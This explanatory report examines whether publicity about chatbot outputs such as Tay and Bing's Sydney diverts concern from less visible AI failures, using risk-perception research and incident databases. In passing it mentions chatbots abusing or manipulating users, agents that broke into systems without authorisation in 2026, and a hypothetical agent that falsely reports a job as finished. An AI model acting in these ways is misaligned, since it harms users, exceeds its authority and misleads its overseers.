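# Whether attention to chatbot outputs has diverted concern from less visible AI failures

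## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Some artificial intelligence (AI) failures are far easier to show people than others. When a chatbot produces something cruel or dangerous, the user can take a screenshot and a newspaper can print it. In this report, conversational harm means harm from what a chatbot says to a user, or an offensive or dangerous output that anyone can quote. Some researchers and critics argue that these cases get more attention than they deserve, and that other AI failures go unexamined as a result.

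The less visible failures leave no short, quotable record, and people find them, if at all, through logs, statistics or long observation. Four kinds come up most often. An AI agent, which takes actions with tools as well as producing text, might overwrite the wrong customer's file and then report the job as finished. A recommender system, which chooses and orders what someone sees in a feed, might show a user slightly angrier posts each month without any one post looking out of place. A correlated failure happens when many automated decisions go wrong on the same cases because they share a model, data or method. For example, a hiring tool might score an applicant badly, and every employer that bought the tool then turns her down. Structural risk builds up through institutions, incentives or dependence, with no single event behind it. For example, a benefits office might rely on software for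 so long that nobody left on the staff can check a case by hand.

The screenshot differs from these four in salience, meaning how readily something draws notice and comes to mind. If people judge how common a danger is by how easily they recall examples (the availability heuristic), a few memorable transcripts could distort their sense of what AI gets wrong. Salience bias means giving a risk more or less weight than its size warrants because of how noticeable it is. A noticeable risk can also be a large one, so the fact that chatbot stories are memorable doesn't by itself show bias.

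### Tay and Sydney

Two Microsoft products were the best-known early examples. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft aimed it at 18-to-24-year-olds and designed it to learn from its conversations, and some users promptly fed it racist material. Tay began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. By that Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for the tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The story was about the tweets themselves, so readers needed no technical knowledge to see what had gone wrong.

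In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, at first preferred the new Bing to Google. A week later he had changed his mind, as he wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He told The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that screenshots of odd Bing replies were already going around when he began his own conversation with the chatbot, which lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney and produced declarations of love for Roose. The *Times* put the exchange on its front page.

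Microsoft responded within days by limiting users to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, a turn being one question and one reply. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That percentage is a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened, and such figures are scarce in this debate. It suggests that very long sessions were unusual, but Microsoft had the most to gain from that conclusion, and 1% of a popular product's conversations can still be a large number.

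An earlier complaint about Sydney complicates the idea that quotable text makes news by itself. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, described a post that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, made on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta had pasted in abusive replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, including a taunt that nobody would listen to any report about it. *Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that codename in India since late 2020. The post was public and as quotable as Roose's transcript, but it drew no wide notice for nearly three months, until Roose, a columnist at a famous newspaper, had a similar experience with a newly famous product.

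### Disproportion, influence and diversion

The complaint about chatbot coverage combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. Disproportion means that conversational harms get a larger share of attention than their share of the harm AI causes. Influence means that this attention changes what lawmakers write and what researchers study. Diversion means that other risks get less money or scrutiny as a result, so that recommender systems, for example, receive less than they would have without the chatbot stories.

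Newspapers could give chatbots far too much coverage, but this would do little damage if legislators ignored it. Chatbot stories could also influence lawmakers without reducing concern about other AI failures, for instance if a chatbot scandal led to a law that also covers loan software. Diversion is harder to establish than skewed coverage or influence on lawmakers, because nobody can observe how much concern other failures would have received without the chatbot stories. It also assumes that the total attention paid to AI is more or less fixed, when a shocking transcript might increase it.

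The influence of publicised AI failures is easy to find inside a single company but harder to trace in laws. Mollman reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described the Tay debacle as a catalysing event for the firm, and Microsoft limited Bing almost immediately after the Sydney stories. *Regulating AI* (2026), a comparison of US state AI committee reports with research papers, found the risk of misinformation in 44% of the committee reports and in 46% of the relevant papers on human-computer interaction. News stories might have put the topic on both agendas, but the committees might instead have read the research, or both groups might have noticed the same real problem. Timing doesn't prove influence either. When a revised AI bill appeared in Congress soon after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging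 Face Incident* cautioned that it might be too soon to credit the break-in for the bill.

Roose's own column gives a small example of diversion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT* (2023) quoted him as no longer believing, after one conversation, that factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He now worried more about their power to influence users. But factual errors also appear in a chatbot's conversations, so his concern shifted from one conversational harm to another, and there is no sign that he became less concerned about anything less visible. The better-known charge that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, which *Dream machine* (2026) attributes to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, has the same logical form and needs the same kind of proof.

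### Measuring disproportion

Disproportion is the one part of the claim that reduces to simple arithmetic:

attention-to-harm ratio = share of attention ÷ share of harm

A ratio of 1 means that a harm gets attention in proportion to its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conversational harms account for 60% of the coverage of AI failures and 20% of the damage. Their ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. All other failures account for the remaining 40% of the coverage and 80% of the damage, so their ratio is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5.

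Researchers can compute this properly for causes of death, because governments count deaths whether or not the news covers them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in three large news outlets. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths and 7% of the coverage, a ratio of about one eighth. In the *New York Times*, homicide had a ratio of 43 and terrorism one of more than 18,000. The terrorism ratio is based on 16 deaths in a single year. Nearly 3,000 people died in the attacks of 2001, and the same coverage set against that toll would give a ratio below 100. When a danger kills many people only in rare years, the ratio depends heavily on which years are counted.

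AI harms have no equivalent of a death register and no common unit, since a wrongly denied insurance claim and a frightening conversation don't add up in any obvious way. Attention, the other half of the ratio, is easier to measure but still difficult. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI mentioned in 16,312 English-language news articles from 2022 to 2024. Content safety, which includes toxic speech, sexual images made without consent and chatbots that encourage violence, appeared in 8.3% of the articles, compared with 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a press preoccupied with offensive chatbots, although some conversational harm, such as political misinformation written by a chatbot, falls under the much larger category of societal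 risks. The main results also omit several categories because the model handled them poorly, and structure and power, the category closest to structural risk, was among the weak ones.

The harm half has a worse problem, which is circularity. To estimate how much damage less visible failures do, an analyst would probably turn to an incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms. But Allaham and colleagues point out that the main databases draw largely on news reports. A failure that no journalist hears about is missing from both the coverage and the harm count. The figures below, again invented, keep the earlier 60% and 20% and add what the records would contain.

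| | Actual harm (units) | Harm in the records (units) | Share of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational harm | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| Less visible failures | 80 | 5 | 40% |

The true ratio for conversational harm is still 3. But an analyst with only the records sees 15 units out of 20, a share of 75%, and computes 60 ÷ 75 = 0.8, which suggests that chatbots get slightly too little attention. So a reassuring ratio from an incident database can neither refute nor support the claim, and people who already believe there is a lot of hidden harm can assume any amount of it.

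The solution is to look for harm without relying on news coverage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a healthcare algorithm that used spending on care as a proxy for how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed this. No single patient's score would have looked strange, so someone would have to compare groups to see the error. Each such comparison gives a minimum estimate of the hidden harm in one place, but we can't infer much about the total from it.

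### Predictive and generative AI

The most developed version of the claim comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student and co-author. They distinguish generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces text or images, from predictive AI, which estimates what a person will do or what will happen to them. Institutions then act on these estimates, for example when a court sets bail or an employer rejects an application. In *‘AI Snake Oil’*, a Princeton Engineering interview given about two years after ChatGPT appeared, Narayanan said that people and policymakers worry about generative AI, while the kind with the most impact on people's lives is "by far, predictive AI".

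He relied on a saying of the security expert Bruce Schneier, "if it's in the news, don't worry about it". In *Virginia Tech Lesson*, Schneier reasoned that news is by definition something that hardly ever happens. The rule works well for long-established dangers such as car crashes, but it is much less reliable for a new technology, whose first failures will be rare simply because it is new.

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes a prediction tool that estimated an 85-year-old Medicare patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. After 17 days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped. Companies also sell software that they say can judge a job applicant's warmth from a thirty-second video, but they have published no verifiable evidence that it works. Tools that help decide who stays in jail before trial are only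 slightly more accurate than guessing, according to evidence cited in the book. These failures are hard to show in a screenshot because the software gives a number to an institution, and the person concerned sees only a refusal.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that predictive tools do serious harm out of sight, and Narayanan's remark about policymakers amounts to a claim of influence. In the interview and the book's account of these cases, they support "by far" with examples and an argument about how widely institutions use such tools. They don't tally the harm on either side, so their judgement can't be used to calculate the ratio. Predictive AI is also not always hidden. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with helping to expose both the COMPAS tool, which American courts used to predict reoffending, and the Dutch child benefit scandal.

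Narayanan's division between predictive and generative AI is also a little dated, because it doesn't match the division between hidden and visible systems. A recommender system falls on the predictive side because it guesses what a user will click on, but the agents that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes as acting against real systems without authorisation run on the same sort of generative model as a chatbot.

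### Why visible failures might deserve the attention

Kapoor himself has made part of the opposing case. In VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*, an interview from before the book came out, he said that product safety matters hugely once 200 million people use a product every day, and that generative AI needs more guardrails. He also complained that its makers published nothing on how people used their products, whereas Facebook issued quarterly reports on hate speech. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether a shocking transcript is rare or common, so heavy coverage is reasonable, at least for a while.

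Conversational harm can be grave, too. Allaham and colleagues' content safety category includes an item about Jaswant Singh Chail, whom a chatbot called Sarai encouraged in his plan to kill the Queen of England. A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that attention is misplaced, because attention might do more good in one place than another. Our World in Data doesn't ask newspapers to match their coverage to the death toll, noting that a paper that did would be dull and soon go out of business.

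Publicity may also help companies find and fix failures. Scott, responding to Roose in 2023, said he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, since such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar argument about the agent incidents of 2026, saying that institutions should welcome them as a chance to prepare for worse. Scott had obvious reasons to say this, since his product had just embarrassed him. Gupta's forum post was also in the open, but that wasn't enough. The Microsoft representative who answered it seemed to have no idea what was going on, according to the information designer who later spotted the exchange. Roose's transcript described much the same behaviour, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days of it reaching the front page.

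## Psychology experiments on vividness and judged risk

Critics who say that memorable chatbot stories distort people's sense of AI's dangers are relying on the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) introduced the idea and reported ten studies with about 1,500 participants. The heuristic usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example easy to recall.

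### The lists of names

To test the idea, Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names. Two lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Richard Nixon counted as very famous and the senator William Fulbright as less famous. After listening, 99 people judged whether their list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. The famous names were also easier to recall. Another 86 people wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

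Someone who remembers Tay and Sydney but can't name a failed benefits algorithm might overestimate chatbot failures in the same way. But the lists were almost evenly split, so a slight distortion was enough to lead people to the wrong answer. We can't infer that people would judge a group of 10 to be larger than a group of 100.

In a second study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five letters that appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first. In English text, K is the third letter about twice as often as it is the first, but words that start with K are much easier to think of. Of the 152 people, 105 thought that most of the five letters appeared more often in first position. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, so carelessness probably wasn't the cause.

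Tversky and Kahneman remarked that many readers must have felt an accident was more likely after passing an overturned car, or an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one. These examples are the part of the work closest to news coverage, but the two ran no experiment on either.

### Judged causes of death

Five years later, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied judgments of real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They arranged 41 causes of death in the United States into 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair killed more people and by how many times. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as stroke. The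 students also judged that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

People could generally pick the deadlier of two causes of death when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. In a later experiment, students estimated yearly deaths from each cause after learning that car accidents killed about 50,000 people a year. The table compares some of their average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme guesses) with the official figures and with the number of deaths that Lichtenstein and colleagues counted in 184 days of a local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*.

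| Cause | Deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

The students' estimates contain two separate errors. They guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones, and they also guessed higher for some causes than for others of similar frequency. They guessed fewer than half the true number of homicides, and overestimated homicide only relative to other causes, such as suicide, which killed more people but got a lower guess. Popular summaries of this research often leave out this distinction and list homicide as a danger that people overestimate.

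The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, and it never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes of death, including diabetes and breast cancer. How often a cause appeared in the paper predicted the second kind of error better than any other single measure the researchers tried. Still, the students' estimates tracked the official death rates more closely than the newspaper's coverage did, which suggests that they had not simply absorbed that coverage.

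Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller study of newspapers in 1979. According to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, their main result was that newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those on deaths from disease and accidents. The same passage puts deaths from disease at almost 1,000 times the number of homicides. That figure is probably a slip, since the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92, but coverage was far out of proportion to deaths either way. Roughly the same pattern has continued. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by the doctoral candidate Calvin Isch, which found that homicide and terrorism get far more coverage than chronic disease,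 although chronic disease causes 70% of American deaths.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They told one group of students that publicity and memorable details inflate judgements, and asked them to avoid this. These students did no better than students who got no warning. The researchers then showed people earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked them to improve on them. Among people who had read an explanation of the bias, 53.8% of answers were closer to the truth than the earlier average, compared with 52.4% among people who hadn't. The groups had only 22 to 30 people each, and none received the actual death rates. But if the result holds for AI, telling readers that chatbot scandals are overexposed will do little without figures on the other failures.

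### Evidence against the simple story

For decades, textbooks took these findings to mean that the news warps people's estimates of risk. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested this interpretation. Pachur screened 816 articles that cited or might have repeated the 1978 research. He found only two other datasets that measured both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death, one from Germany with 45 participants and one from Switzerland with 85. He classified 22 causes as dramatic, such as homicide and floods, and 17 as undramatic, such as diabetes, and left two unclassified. He then compared each cause's true rank with its rank in media coverage and in people's estimates.

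Dramatic causes ranked too high in media coverage in all three countries, but in people's estimates only in the American data. Pachur measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The factor was 8.2 for the American estimates, which is moderate support for the effect, and about 0.22 for both the German and the Swiss estimates. For the three datasets together it was 0.14, so the data were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference.

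Pachur found that a better predictor of people's estimates was the number of deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew. Media coverage added nothing once he accounted for this and the true death rates. People may discount what they remember from the news when they know it is a poor guide. This weakens the claim that chatbot headlines make people miscount AI failures but doesn't refute it, since three datasets are few and comparing ranks can miss errors of size. Someone who ranks tornadoes correctly could still think they kill ten times as many people as they do.

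People may also find it harder to count AI failures among their friends than deaths. Many people have watched a chatbot get something wrong, or know someone who has. But an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects seldom learns that software made the decision, so her friends can't count her case. If people judge how common failures are from their friends and acquaintances, they could underestimate the less visible ones even if they never read the news. This is a guess, because nobody in these datasets judged AI failures. If it is right, cutting back on chatbot coverage wouldn't fix the error.

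In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory experiments on vividness, meaning how concrete, emotional and easily pictured a piece of information is. They found it hard to demonstrate that vivid information sways judgement more than dull information. They distinguished vividness from salience, where something draws attention to one part of a scene at the expense of the rest, and that part then gets too much weight. Many vividness experiments gave each participant a single message, vivid or dull, with nothing competing for attention. On a front page a chatbot scandal competes with other stories, so those experiments don't refute the claim that chatbots have diverted concern from less visible AI failures. But supporters of that claim need evidence about competition between stories, not just evidence that chatbot transcripts are gripping.

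Later studies also found that vividness had weak or mixed effects. Collins, Taylor and colleagues reported in 1988 that people expected colourful messages to be more persuasive than plain ones, but in their experiments they were not. The same expectation may explain some of the confidence that shocking transcripts sway the public. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled experiments that compared appeals about one identified victim with appeals about a group or a statistic. The single victim drew more help, but the average correlation was only about 0.05, so the type of appeal explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in responses. A 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while personal stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

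### Experiments with AI risks

Only a few experiments on AI itself address anything close to this question. The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes one that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. They wrote two versions for each risk, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, gave each person one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after reading it.

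All the stories raised concern, including the statistical ones. Stories with an individual victim raised it significantly more, but the difference was small (a coefficient of 0.06 on the concern measure). Ward and her colleagues attribute nearly all of the difference to vividness, because participants rated the individual stories as more vivid, and the difference mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for those ratings. But the researchers didn't randomly assign vividness, so the ratings might partly reflect how worried a reader already felt.

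The post contradicts itself about which stories were more vivid. Its text and regression, which code individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, indicate that the individual stories were more vivid. Its chart caption, which uses 0 and 1, indicates that they were less vivid. The caption is probably wrong. The part of the effect that ran through vividness was −0.04, which under the regression's coding means that statistical stories produced less concern by this route. If the statistical stories had been more vivid, vividness would have to lower concern, contrary to the post's conclusion. Only the raw ratings could confirm the error.

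In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a different way to make a risk feel real, which was to help people write stories about their own lives under some future event. They built a system that asks about a person's circumstances, invents a plausible beginning, and suggests continuations that the person can accept or reject. The AI is only a writing tool here, and the two risks in the experiments were cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. In the science experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The researchers compared them with people who read an expert-written story on the topic and people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

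In both experiments the personal stories made the risk feel closer than the expert-written story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effects on policy attitudes were less consistent. Compared with the expert story, support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and the gain over unrelated writing was too small to distinguish from chance. The expert story in the science experiment was about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer, so the stories differed in subject as well as personalisation. The effects were larger among people who knew little about science funding, while the effect on attitudes was close to zero among better-informed people.

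If this carries over to AI, telling the story of a failure that produces no quotable text could make it feel less remote. But that might change very little about what people want the government to do.

Neither experiment compares a chatbot transcript with a silent failure of equal harm. Ward's stories included both biased facial recognition and harmful chatbots, but she reports a comparison between kinds of victim, and the satellite and science experiments involve no AI failure. A direct test would keep the harm the same. For example, participants could read about two failures that each cost 200 people $500 apiece. In one, a chatbot talked them into a bad purchase, and the conversation is printed in full. In the other, an agent misdirected their refunds and left only a line in a log. Participants would then estimate how often each failure happens and divide an inspection budget between the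 two. The estimates would show whether the transcript distorts judged frequency, and the budget would show whether it changes priorities even when the estimates are accurate.

### How private judgements become public alarm

Outside the laboratory, too, people's priorities can differ from their estimates of risk. Someone may know that diabetes kills more people than homicide and still want more money for the police than for diabetes clinics. Pachur says that his results don't contradict the evidence that news coverage affects public agendas and levels of concern. So attention could change politics without distorting anyone's estimates, and there are two theories of how this could happen.

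In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk. Information about an accident passes through "amplification stations", which are people and institutions such as scientists, journalists, officials and friends. Each station picks out some details, drops others and adds an interpretation. The public's reaction can then have costs of its own, including lost sales and new regulations, far from the original victims. Stations can also attenuate a risk, so that a serious hazard gets hardly any response.

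The two complaints about Sydney fit this theory well. The chatbot's replies were much alike, and the main difference was where they were reported, Deepa Gupta's on a support forum and Kevin Roose's in a national newspaper. Newsrooms also filter which incidents get recorded. The theory is less useful as a test because it can describe any public reaction after the fact, from panic to indifference. Calling a risk "amplified" also assumes that someone knows its true size, and nobody knows that for AI harms.

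In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described availability cascades, in which a claim about a danger becomes more believable because people keep hearing it, and then more people repeat it. Some people repeat it because they assume that others know something they don't. Others go along to avoid looking callous or odd. Activists and officials, whom Kuran and Sunstein called availability entrepreneurs, can start or strengthen a cascade on purpose. One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. They argued that the alarm there was greater than the evidence of illness justified, and that it helped push Congress to pass a costly clean-up law. They wanted regulators to have more protection from sudden public demands and better information on comparative risks.

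However, most true warnings also spread through repetition, and people who take a warning seriously because their neighbours do are often being sensible. A fairer check is whether later reports contain new cases or only retell the first one. By that standard, the Sydney story doesn't look like a pure cascade, because Gupta and other users had separately observed similar behaviour before Roose did, although their observations don't show how common it was.

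### When a small accident is a warning

Slovic's 1987 *Science* article, *Perception of Risk*, contains the best reply to the charge that chatbot scandals are trivial. He argued that an accident can matter for what it signals as well as for the damage it does. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and expect occasional crashes. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His best-known example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which killed nobody at the time but had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry.

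On this view, the Sydney conversations mattered regardless of how many people Sydney hurt, because they showed that a large company had released a system without anticipating how it would behave in long sessions. Companies now build agents on the same kind of model. Someone who worried more about AI after reading Roose's transcript may have drawn a reasonable inference from one case without misjudging how common such cases were.

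How much to infer depends on how likely the incident would have been if nothing were seriously wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a new system has a dangerous flaw. Suppose also that a certain kind of disturbing incident has a 50% chance of surfacing if the flaw exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. After one such incident, the chance of a flaw is:

(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 34%

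Even if the incident harmed nobody, it would be good reason for concern. Now suppose millions of people use the system and many of them try to make it misbehave, so that a disturbing transcript would have a 45% chance of surfacing even from a sound product. The same calculation gives about 5.5%, barely higher than before the transcript surfaced. How much a shocking transcript reveals about a system therefore depends heavily on how many people use it and how hard they look for bad behavior. Roose's case is somewhere between the two. He pushed the chatbot towards its limits, but earlier users had met similar replies without, as far as anyone knows, planning to write a newspaper column about it.

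Slovic's argument supports attention to chatbots mainly because their outputs are evidence about systems built on similar models. A strange conversation reveals very little about whether a court's risk score works. The argument also applies to failures that never make the news. The healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was a warning about any other tool that uses spending as a stand-in for illness, but only people who compared the groups or read about the comparison could have known about it.

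## What news reports and incident databases record

Critics of chatbot coverage are partly right to suspect that incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports, over-represent failures that are easy to quote. But the databases also miss most of the harm that occurs in chatbot conversations.

### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation's shared accident records. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that specialist teams investigate air accidents, and that the industry credits these records with much of the improvement in safety. Sean McGregor started the AI database with the same aim, but it has no investigators. People submit links through a web form, and editors group those that describe the same event. An entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part.

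By mid-2026, only 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 links submitted, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most of these contributors read an article about an incident and sent it in, though some also set up keyword alerts or used translation software to find stories in other languages.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a far more automated monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The software works in four-day windows, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a second incident. The monitor also picks up warnings and trend pieces that describe no particular event.

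These differences greatly affect the totals. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) later screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, including duplicates of cases in two other databases, which left 6,129. The OECD's raw total therefore partly reflects how its software groups articles.

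### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a database:

1. Detection: the harm happens in a form that someone could notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
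6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Their example of a harm that is likely to get through is a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. The user notices the harm at once and knows it came from a chatbot. Posting a screenshot both documents and discloses it, so one person can get the case past four filters in about a minute. Newspapers then cover it, a contributor submits an article to an incident database, and the editors have a dated event with a named company.

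One example of a harm likely to be missing from news reports and incident databases is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English isn't the main language. A rejected borrower can't detect the pattern because she can't see her neighbours' rejections. If she suspects something, she will probably blame her income before she blames software. The lender holds the scores and has no reason to publish them. Nobody has the money to sue, and no journalist writes about it. Even if a good local article appeared, database contributors who mostly read English might miss it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

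A case reaches the database only if it passes all six filters, so modest differences in the chance of passing each one compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a biased credit decision has a 50% chance. About 53% of the chatbot cases would reach the database (0.9^6), compared with about 1.6% of the credit cases (0.5^6). If the two harms were equally common, the database would hold about 34 chatbot cases for every credit case.

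Mengesha and colleagues rated the chances of inclusion as high, moderate or low by judgement, without measuring actual pass rates. Measuring them would be hard because undetected harms can't be counted. The judgements at least don't come from a hostile outsider, since McGregor is a co-author.

Less visible failures do sometimes get recorded, usually because someone was able to force an inspection of the system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes one such case. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many recipients complained that their hours had been cut although their health hadn't changed. Neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the fault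 until a lawsuit made them inspect the software, which had miscalculated the needs of more than 19% of recipients. Without the lawsuit, the complaints would not have led to a recorded incident. An AI agent's mistake can be even harder to discover, because the only trace may be in logs that the company itself controls.

### What the databases contain

Two attempts to sort the database entries gave more mixed results than we would expect if the filters favoured chatbots as strongly as in the invented numbers. In that case, chatbot outrages should dominate the databases.

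Hoffmann drew a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and classified each by how the harm came about. Three of her categories cover intentional harm: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses an ordinary one, or an attacker tampers with one. The other three cover unintentional harm. An AI failure is an error, malfunction or biased output. A failure of human oversight happens when the person supervising a system doesn't catch its mistakes. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in a setting it doesn't suit.

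AI failures were the largest group, with 89 of the 200 incidents, though an incident can belong to more than one group. They include chatbots that threatened users and the courtroom tool COMPAS, which wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Separating the quotable failures from the less visible ones would require going back to the individual cases. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, as with some apps that produce fake nude images.

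Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-represented because news reports favour events that grab attention or fit a current debate. One of her examples is a Starbucks scheduling program that matched staff to predicted customer numbers. It worked as intended, but gave workers unstable hours and shift changes at short notice. Another is a gunshot-detection system in Chicago. A 2024 evaluation found that it doubled officers' daily trips to suspected gunfire, so they took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. Both systems caused harm without making an error that could be quoted. Hoffmann also mentions harms that don't fit an event-based format at all because they don't usually happen on a particular day, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

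Allmendinger and colleagues found a different mix when they combined three databases, including the OECD monitor. Of 9,001 incidents since 2016, 43% involved malicious use, which covers scams, disinformation and cyberattacks. Only 13% were classed as AI safety, failures and limitations. These figures don't contradict Hoffmann's, because she counts biased and false outputs as failures, while Allmendinger and colleagues put them in other categories. Whether most recorded AI harm is malicious therefore depends on the choice of database and categories. Neither breakdown consists mainly of chatbots saying terrible things.

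Counting entries also hides how many people each failure affected. The journalists who exposed COMPAS analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people, and Hoffmann estimates that the tool contributed to thousands of unjust decisions over two years. A single rude chatbot transcript would also count as one entry. Even if less visible failures were as likely to be recorded as quotable ones, an incident count would understate failures that repeat the same error on thousands of people.

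### Why reports per incident do not measure attention

The AI Incident Database attaches several reports to many of its incidents, but the number of reports may be an unreliable measure of how much attention an incident received. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, an average of about five per incident. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58.

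The database contains reports that somebody chose to submit. Most submitters sent one, while a handful sent hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors of the database. If contributors submit 3 of the 400 news articles about one incident, and an interested editor submits all 12 articles about another, the second incident looks four times as prominent by reports per incident. The count also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a paragraph in a trade newsletter. Older cases have had more time to collect reports, since lawsuits and anniversaries prompt new ones.

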